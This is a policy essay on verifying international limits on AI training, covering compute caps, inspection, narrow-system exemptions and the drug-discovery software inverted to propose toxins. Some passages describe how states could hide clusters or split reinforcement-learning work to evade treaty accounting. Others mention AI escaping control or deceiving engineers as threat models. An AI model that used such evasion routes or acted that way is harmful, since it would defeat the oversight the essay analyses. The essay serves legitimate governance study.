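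At first sight, a training run has the same problem as a finished model, since nobody can tell from outside what it is for. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the chips draw about the same power whether the numbers represent medical journals or intercepted radio messages. But an observer can estimate how large the run is. Its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations *C*, is

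*C* = *n* × *s* × *u* × *t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *s* the top speed of each, *u* the share of that speed they achieve and *t* the running time. An inspector can count the chips, look up their speed and time the run. The share *u* is harder to measure, but it can't exceed 1, so the inspector can calculate a maximum without seeing any code or data.

A treaty could therefore limit how much training anyone does, whatever the purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they set the same size limit for peaceful nuclear explosions as for weapons tests.

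### A limit and a presumption

The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their plan limits training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

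The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a declared facility under supervision. The H100 is a data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The last column below shows how long the largest group allowed without supervision would take to reach each limit.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
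|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | Up to 15 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 15 days to 4 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 4 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, starting from a model older than the treaty | Banned | More than 5 months |

Each H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second in the standard 16-bit format. At 50% utilisation, 16 of them do about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they need about 15 days for 10²² operations and about 4 years for 10²⁴. (The draft's commentary gives half these times because it assumes a less precise 8-bit format, in which the chips run twice as fast.) A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the ban by accident, and a cheat with only 16 chips would need years to do so.

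For a run between the limits, the developer must submit all its training code and data beforehand and may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

Under Article II, development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Some drug laws make a similar assumption. In Singapore, for example, the law presumes that anyone with more than two grams of heroin intends to sell it, unless they prove otherwise.

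The draft is stricter than that, because Article II gives no way to rebut the presumption afterwards, although a later article sets up a process for disputes. A government that secretly trained a very large model to find cancer drugs would be in the same position as one that wanted superintelligence. Inspectors would need evidence only that the run was too big and unauthorised, not the government's emails or its scientists' testimony. A sincere developer would have to ask for permission first. The technical body could grant exceptions, for instance for medical technology, and would then have to consider the model's purpose. But it would do so before the run, with access to the code and data, and the applicant would have to persuade it.

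This approach addresses the problem of purpose, at least for the danger the drafters care most about, a system that escapes control whatever its builder intended. It addresses military use less completely, because an army could keep using any existing model, or train a small one to guide drones, without exceeding a limit.

### How quickly a hidden cluster could cheat

Inspectors would still need to find the chips to enforce the rule. The draft's commentary assesses how hard that would be for data centres of different sizes, and the same calculation as before shows how long each would take to exceed the ban's limit.

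| H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 23 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 8 months |

The draft gives states 120 days to bring their chips into declared facilities and requires them to update their registers every 90 days. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a banned training run between two updates, so the draft also relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, sales records and inspections at short notice. The drafters set the ban below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, so training a dangerous model in secret would probably take longer than the table shows.

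Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a regime must find the cluster before someone has trained and copied the model, because detecting the run after that provides information but no warning.

### The secrets an inspector would learn

Daley examines a milder agreement, under which the United States and China could continue training models but would have to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if the two did not match.

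To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what data passes between them and what they are computing. From this, the monitor could also work out how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for its armed forces or intelligence services. Even a series of totals alone could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

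Daley expects these worries to reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about cheating. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. He compares this with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could not settle the number, because each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

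Under his remedy, which he calls filterability, monitoring equipment would separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the monitor had collected and kept. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible arrangement. States would install single-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build another data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could analyse sensitive records without revealing them.

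None of this is ready. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it is conjecture whether such methods would work against a hostile state.

Monitoring the scale of training should still expose less than investigating its purpose, since the number of operations doesn't reveal what a model learned. The MIRI draft loses much of this advantage for medium-sized runs, where inspectors can see all the code and data. A government might find it easier to accept a complete ban on large runs than to show a rival how it conducts medium-sized ones.

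### Training against inference

Most declared data centres would keep running existing models for customers, so inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were training a model or only running one.

With the methods of 2025, training and inference look different from outside. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same weights and constantly exchange adjustments, so they need much faster connections than inference does, where a small group of chips can answer a customer without contacting the others. The draft would let inspectors limit those connections and repeat a sample of the declared work to check whether it gives the declared results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

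Reinforcement learning weakens this distinction because the model's attempts at each problem are inference. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and trains only on the best, inference accounts for 16/19 of the arithmetic, or about 84%.

A state could generate a model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks in a data centre that officially served customers, then move the successful ones to a smaller cluster for training. The saved text might look like ordinary output from a programming assistant. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but its definition of a training run doesn't specify whether to include attempts generated weeks earlier in another data centre. Negotiators could include them, but inspectors would then need to know how the attempts were used, which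 they couldn't learn from the number of operations.

Different hardware might help restrict development. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years during which factories would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, told Nautilus magazine (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*) that the chips could even block any model from running without approval.

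This would create a physical difference where the technology has none, much as Vaynman and Volpe suggest for military systems. The new chips could still run the attempts in reinforcement learning, but they could not update the weights, at least not efficiently. Companies have already installed enormous numbers of older chips, which somebody would have to destroy, or else guard or monitor until they wore out.

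### Progress without a larger training run

A limit on training compute also assumes that compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms make it a worse guide every year. The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen to a third each year. After *k* years, a run that once took 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ / 3ᵏ

After four years that is about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could do in 18 days. A small company with no declared facility could then train a model that the treaty had banned at the start. Some advances also come in jumps. Another estimate in the draft is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself.

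MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls limits on large training runs "a solid start" but warns that better algorithms and hardware will make dangerous AI easier to build over time. The draft agreement would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, faster AI chips, and ways to spread training over many small sites. It would ban some of this research and let some continue under government monitoring. Work on particular applications would remain unrestricted.

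The presumption works much less well for research, which has no measurable threshold like 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a university team finds a way to train weather models with a tenth of the compute. If the method also works for language models, the team has advanced a banned field without intending to. Officials would have to judge what the method could be used for, which is a version of the question about purpose that the compute limit was meant to avoid.

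The list of approved techniques helps a little, because an inspector who finds an unfamiliar algorithm in a monitored run has evidence of unauthorised research, whatever its aim. But this catches only people who use the algorithm in a monitored run. To catch anyone else, the drafters would depend on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

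Daley notes that a model can also gain abilities without further training by using more compute at inference, as models did in AISI's simulated cyberattacks. Better software around a model can have a similar effect. The draft wouldn't cover these gains because its list of regulated development methods leaves out prompting and anything else that doesn't change the weights. Daley accepts this limitation and treats training compute as a warning sign that will need replacing as the technology changes.

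### Models that already exist

A ban on training doesn't remove models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. The drafters don't think governments could stop people from using those models. They would instead ban further training of them above a separate limit of 10²³ operations.

They concede that this is enough only while existing models are fairly safe. They write that governments "must apply controls to both inference and training" if someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe through inference. The same would apply to a system that could automate much of AI research, because it could find better algorithms that make small training runs dangerous. They accept that controls on inference would be more intrusive.

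In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously reach that level. Newer evidence weakens that judgement. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by Fist, Khan and colleagues on the economist Noah Smith's blog, describes AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network on every attempt. Neither proves that a current model could cause a catastrophe, but a treaty signed now would probably need rules on use from the first day.

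Those rules would bring back the difficulty of telling peaceful uses from dangerous ones, because nobody can tell a hospital's use of a model from a hacker's by the total number of operations. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged that telling benign AI from dangerous AI is a challenge for verification. A limit on training can keep the problem from growing, but the models that already exist when it takes effect remain dual-use.

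### Costs and objections

Restricting development whatever its purpose would forgo the benefits of models that nobody would build. An article in Lawfare calls AI disarmament a nonstarter, even if it made war less dangerous, because powerful AI will speed up science, cure diseases and create great wealth. The drafters acknowledge this loss but reply that people could keep using today's models, and that a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, would be unacceptable in any other field. Their reply depends on that estimate, and a reader who puts the risk at one in ten thousand might reasonably prefer the benefits of new models.

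Governments also want the military and economic power that AI could bring. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that the United States and China are investing so heavily because AI could greatly amplify a state's power. The MIRI draft would give up the American lead, as its drafters acknowledge. They accept this because they expect superintelligence to endanger whichever country builds it. A government that doesn't share this belief has little reason to sign.

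Restrictions on research face constitutional limits in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning government suppression of speech before publication, which American courts seldom allow. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which suggests that limits on training would be easier to defend in court than limits on ideas. The draft's precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment a private citizen thinks of it. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

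The drafters call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend this one as unavoidable. They argue that if algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which would be worse than restricting research.

A related objection is that a government able to track chips, inspect training and question scientists could abuse those powers. The drafters reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This reply assumes that superintelligence is coming. The drafters also propose narrow legal powers and multilateral oversight, though critics of surveillance may doubt that such promises will be kept.

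Inspection alone cannot stop a country that openly defies the agreement. The draft relies first on export controls, then on diplomacy and sanctions, and finally on unspecified means of disrupting the project. The presumption could become dangerous here, because if a country exceeded the limit for an innocent reason, such as a drug company's counting mistake, the treaty would direct other governments to assume the worst.

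### Declarations, audits and pacing

Milder rules would leave development legal but make it more visible or slower. One example is Daley's agreement, under which states would declare large runs. It needs no presumption, because a run's legality depends only on whether it was declared, not on its purpose. It offers less protection, since a state could declare a dangerous run and then finish it.

Governments could build on this with national rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes risk assessments, approval before training and reports on how data centres use their chips, with an international agency to monitor the national systems. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what a trusted system might confirm without exposing company secrets, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the uses of a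 model. Such a system remains an ambition, and a model's uses would be much harder to confirm than the size of its training run.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, a Just Security article, that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that they can verify and independent auditors can check. Whatever a company's motives, an auditor could confirm that it had tested a model before release or had kept its agents isolated. But an audit works best under a government that can punish the company for lying. Between rival states, the auditor needs the kind of access that Daley expects those states to resist.

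American law has only begun to require such audits. Tam reports in *United States*, a November 2026 survey, that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while bills in Congress to mandate audits have not yet passed.

The main new idea of 2026 is "pacing", or slowing frontier AI enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei called for it in September, but according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he explicitly did not mean a halt to training. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally global coordination. The Center for American Progress made a similar case to governments, arguing that AI control is limited more by time than by chips or money.

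Proposals differ in what they would slow. Fist and colleagues focus on AI that does AI research. They would set thresholds for when this becomes severely risky, and give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. Their plan requires someone to classify research. An experiment that makes an AI researcher more reliable may count as safety work and still speed up development, so a company would have some freedom to choose how to label it.

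*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that the government first get more information. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research and how humans supervised it, and report important changes within four business days.

Limits on compute apply whether a model is labelled civilian or dangerous. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares such limits with rules that make companies wait longer before releasing a finished model. It argues that a delay doesn't really pace development, because the developer's abilities keep growing. A delay also leaves the developer free to use the model, a weakness it shares with customer safeguards.

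ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If that is right, the United States could slow down somewhat by itself and keep its lead. It would be regulating its own companies, whose records it can demand by law, and would not need to prove to Beijing what any model is for. The estimate is uncertain, though, and a national slowdown would not stop China from eventually training the same models.

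### The talks between the United States and China

Any international limit on training would need both the United States and China, and by the beginning of December 2026 neither had agreed to one, though they had agreed to talk. Around the middle of the year, Beijing announced that a summit had led to an official dialogue on AI, while Washington at first issued no statement of its own, according to the Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The center warned that mistrust over intentions, access and verification would make the talks harder, and that neither government yet had a mature system for regulating frontier AI at home.

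President Xi visited Washington in September. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, lists the results as an "incident line" for AI emergencies, a short extension of the trade truce and a promise to meet again within two months. Xi did not agree to slow AI down, and President Trump also opposed doing so. China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering, and the article notes that he had paired it with tighter export controls meant to keep the democracies ahead. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November elections, still treats a treaty with China as something Washington might one day want.

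Scholars disagree about whether the United States and China could reach a deal. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Daley is more cautious and thinks monitoring appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, because a leader who expects lasting dominance has no reason to give warning of it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual one.

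A common limit on training would be hard to reconcile with these positions even if inspectors could verify it perfectly. Capping both countries at the same number of operations would require the United States to give up its chance to stay ahead, while freezing each country at its current level would keep China behind. The incident line avoids this dispute because it requires neither government to reveal or limit any training.

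## Exempting narrow systems instead of peaceful uses

Plans to restrict AI development usually exempt narrow systems, which are built for one task or field, such as driving a car. A government could then keep some of the most useful kinds of AI. Inspectors would have to determine how much a system can do, but not what its owner intends.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains two exemptions of this kind. Under Article IV, the treaty's technical body may authorise "carveouts" for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe. These could allow a supervised training run that would otherwise be banned for its size, or make approval the default for a smaller one. Article VIII restricts research on general-purpose AI but encourages application-specific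 work, including drug discovery, medical diagnosis, materials science and climate modelling, provided it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". The draft doesn't define "application-specific", so officials would have to decide what qualifies.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would permit a wider range of systems. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most serious dangers arise when a system combines three properties. These are autonomy (acting with little human oversight), generality (doing many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained it for) and intelligence (matching human experts at what it does best). His rules become stricter with each property:

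| System | Example | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | No requirement | Sometimes a safety case |
| Strong in two | MuZero, which learns to play many games | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Full artificial general intelligence | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and a permanent shutdown switch |
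| Above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | | Banned until states agree to raise the cap | Banned until states agree to raise the cap |

(A safety case is a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low.)

Aguirre's "Tool AI" therefore includes some general systems, as long as they are weak or passive, or people can reliably control them. He would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm, even without proof of fault. But he admits the properties are hard to separate, because improving one tends to improve the others, and a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. Developers already run frontier models as agents on long tasks, so the leading models would probably need approval under his plan.

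Many narrow systems are too small to need an exemption. Aguirre puts AlphaFold's training compute at about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Sixteen H100 chips could complete that training in about seven hours. Even the stricter draft agreement would leave a run of that size unsupervised.

### Telling narrow from general

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two kinds of system differ. It is written for domestic regulators and does not propose a test for a treaty, but an inspector could use most of its distinctions.

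To build a task-specific system, developers choose a task, collect examples with the right answers, and train the system to reproduce those answers. They pretrain a general-purpose model with no particular job in mind, using self-supervision, in which the right answers come from the data itself. Pretraining gives the model an internal representation of language that it can use for many jobs.

A task-specific system also usually has to be rebuilt from scratch to do a new task, whereas a general-purpose model may need only a different instruction or some fine-tuning. Task-specific systems are easier to evaluate, too. Testers can hold back some examples from training and see how often the system gets them right, but no set of examples covers everything people might do with a general-purpose model. Wang and colleagues consider size and internal design less important, because these mostly reflect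 how developers currently build models.

Three systems show how the criteria work:

| | Protein-structure predictor | Driving system | Medical chatbot built on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | Predict a protein's shape | Drive a vehicle | No single task |
| Training data | Mainly protein sequences and known structures | Mainly recordings and simulations of driving | Much of the internet, then medical material |
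| Range of tasks | One | One, in varied conditions | Whatever the underlying model can do |
| Adapting it to unrelated work | Rebuild it | Usually rebuild it | Change the instructions or fine-tune it |
| Evaluation | Compare with measured structures | Count errors and crashes, though the worst are rare | Tests cover only some uses |

The protein-structure predictor is narrow by every criterion. The chatbot is general, even if it answers only medical questions. Wang and colleagues say that a general-purpose model is still general-purpose after a developer fine-tunes it for one prediction task. The underlying abilities remain, and whoever holds the weights can change the restrictions.

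A company could try to get around this by using the frontier model to train a smaller medical one. Aguirre's method of counting compute would make that harder, because it would include the operations that went into the larger model in the smaller model's total. A chatbot trained from scratch only on medical text would more plausibly count as narrow, but it would probably not work as well.

Driving is a less obvious case. The task is fixed, but Aguirre points out that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road. A good driver knows, for instance, that a child may follow a ball into the street. Developers can provide such knowledge by starting from a general-purpose model, as Waymo did in 2024 with EMMA, an experimental driving model based on Google's Gemini. An exemption for "self-driving vehicles" could therefore cover a general-purpose model used to steer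 a car, unless negotiators also specified how developers had to build the system.

Inspectors could check whether a system is narrow more easily than they could check its purpose. In a monitored training run, they could see whether the data consisted of protein structures or web pages, and whether the developer had started from an existing model. Most of this evidence is available before training ends, so inspectors could also stop a run that did not qualify for the exemption.

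Developers would have a reason to design around the definition, however. Wang and colleagues compare this with European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may be no safer. An AI company might build fifty narrow systems and a small program that sends each request to the right one. Every part would qualify for the exemption, but the whole product might be nearly as versatile as a general-purpose model. Aguirre welcomes such combinations if people can monitor how the parts work together, so a treaty based on his ideas would have to assess the whole product as well as its parts.

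Wang and colleagues would rather regulate applications than technical features. They accept technical criteria as a last resort, when rules on use are impractical, the danger is severe and plausible, and a technical rule would do more good than harm. They think catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, could justify such criteria. Biology is also a field where narrow systems may themselves be dangerous.

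### A drug-discovery program that proposed poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had software that proposed new molecules as possible medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to explain how someone might misuse this kind of AI. The company's researchers had never considered the question, so they ran the experiment that the OPCW's advisers later described. Their software normally penalised toxic molecules, and they changed it to reward toxicity.

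The program produced about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including a nerve agent, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that this took less than six hours.

These results were computer predictions. The researchers made none of the molecules, so they did not show that the new ones were as poisonous as the software predicted, or that anyone could manufacture them, store them or spread them over a target. They still worried that many companies make molecules to order, with few checks to stop someone from ordering a new poison.

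The developers of the drug-discovery program deliberately gave it information about toxicity so that its medicines wouldn't harm patients, whereas a frontier model picks up dangerous knowledge along with everything else. Removing that information would have made the medicines it proposed worse. Converting the program to a dangerous use also took almost no effort, since the researchers mainly had to change which results it scored as successes.

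Both exemptions would probably cover this program. It was neither general nor autonomous, so Aguirre's basic tiers would require nothing before it was trained, and the draft agreement names drug discovery as a field to encourage. A government that used such a program to develop a chemical weapon would still violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the AI treaty would add no protection.

The researchers suggested that developers offer their models through an online interface and release the code and data only on request. They also suggested that scientists report suspicious work to a hotline and that universities teach students about misuse. These are sensible precautions against outsiders, but a state that owns the software can make the same change the company made.

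### Genome models

Biological design models raise a similar problem and are harder to classify. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter in a sequence. It wasn't trained for a single task, and scientists can use it for many kinds of biological prediction, so by those criteria it is general-purpose. But it works only with genetic sequences, so it can't negotiate a contract or hack a power station. Negotiators would therefore have to decide whether "narrow" means limited to a single task or to a single field.

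This decision matters because Evo 2 is much larger than AlphaFold. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which here is one letter of DNA. The largest version has 40 billion weights and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters, so its training took roughly

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is more than twice the limit at which the draft agreement bans training. A new model of this size would need an exemption, perhaps as medical technology. AlphaFold would not need one, but a large genome model, which is closer to the danger of biological weapons, would.

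Evo 2's developers tried to reduce that danger by leaving out of its training data the genetic sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether such an exclusion lasts, using the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2.

To evaluate the model, researchers fine-tune it on some viruses of the excluded kind and measure how far its improvement extends to other sequences. They also compare how well it predicts virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes) and the effects of mutations before and after fine-tuning. For both, they use probes, small programs that try to read a particular property from the model's internal activity. Probes can reveal information that the model contains but that doesn't appear in its ordinary output.

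As with language models, an inspector would need to try restoring what the filter removed. That may be easier here than with the models O'Brien and colleagues studied, because an attacker could easily find viral genomes for retraining in public databases, which contain a great many of them. The exclusion also makes the original model less useful for research on vaccines and antiviral drugs.

### What narrowness protects against

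A system's narrowness doesn't determine whether its use is peaceful. A weapons laboratory may use a narrow model to design poisons, while a school may use a general-purpose one only for homework. Aguirre allows for this in a footnote, suggesting stricter treatment for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive. That correction is reasonable, but it depends on judging which fields are dangerous, not on the system's breadth.

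Limiting a system to a narrow task protects best against loss of control. A program that only predicts protein shapes has no evident way to plan an escape, deceive an engineer or copy itself to another computer. Narrow systems can still fail badly. A fault in a driving system, for example, could kill people in many cars at once. But the failure would be confined to driving, and the manufacturer could switch the system off without the system resisting.

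Exempting only narrow systems would also limit general military advantage. A new frontier model may improve several military activities at once, such as planning, intelligence analysis, hacking and weapons research, and a rival may not know which ones. A narrow system usually improves only one activity, so rivals can more easily predict its effects and prepare for them.

Some single activities matter a lot in war, however. The small targeting models that Ukraine uses are narrow, and software that drives a family car could, with changes, drive a supply truck or an armed vehicle. A government that feared an enemy's drones more than the enemy's planning staff would gain little from a treaty with this exemption and would need a separate agreement about drones.

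Narrow systems can also become more dangerous when people combine them with existing general-purpose models, which the draft agreement leaves in use. A non-specialist might ask such a model to operate a molecular design program and explain the results, which would require no new training run. Negotiators could restrict the most sensitive biological and chemical tools separately, but they would then have to decide which laboratories may use them and for what, as they would under a purpose test.

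### The cost to drug discovery

If a treaty allowed only narrow systems, pharmaceutical companies would keep many useful tools. The research review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes software that searches genetic and protein data for possible drug targets, the parts of the body's chemistry that a medicine could act on. Other programs predict which of millions of compounds are likely to bind to a target, so chemists need to test far fewer. Ren, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, report using AlphaFold to help find a new molecule that inhibits the protein CDK20. This is a good example of what a narrow system can contribute, although an inhibitor is only an early step towards a medicine, and most of the team worked for Insilico Medicine, a company that develops drugs with AI.

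Frontier models can also help by reading the scientific literature, writing software to analyse an experiment, suggesting the next one and running specialised programs. Anthropic's results with Mythos 5, including the tenfold speed-up in parts of drug design, suggest that this help can be substantial. Anthropic also claims that such models can beat specialised protein models. If other researchers confirm this, it would weaken the argument that narrow tools could replace general ones. But both claims come from the company that sells the models, and they cover only a few tasks.

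A tenfold gain in some steps would shorten the whole process by much less. Suppose that developing a drug takes *T* years, and AI makes a share *p* of that work *k* times as fast. The time saved is

*pT*(1 − 1/*k*)

According to the review, drug development often takes more than a decade. If AI does one year of a 12-year project ten times as fast, the company saves about 11 months. If AI speeds up three years of the work that much, the company saves about 2.7 years. Clinical trials would still take time, because doctors have to wait to see how patients respond. A model could help more by choosing better drugs to test, since most candidates that enter trials fail.

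The loss also depends on what else a treaty permits. Under the draft agreement, companies would lose only future improvements, since existing frontier models stay in use. A ban on all general-purpose models would cause a much larger loss.

Aguirre argues that biologists and chemists with powerful tools could achieve most of what people hope for from more general AI. He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because humanity can wait until it knows how to build more general systems safely, and almost everyone will still benefit. Most people may still benefit, but patients who die before the delayed treatments arrive will not.
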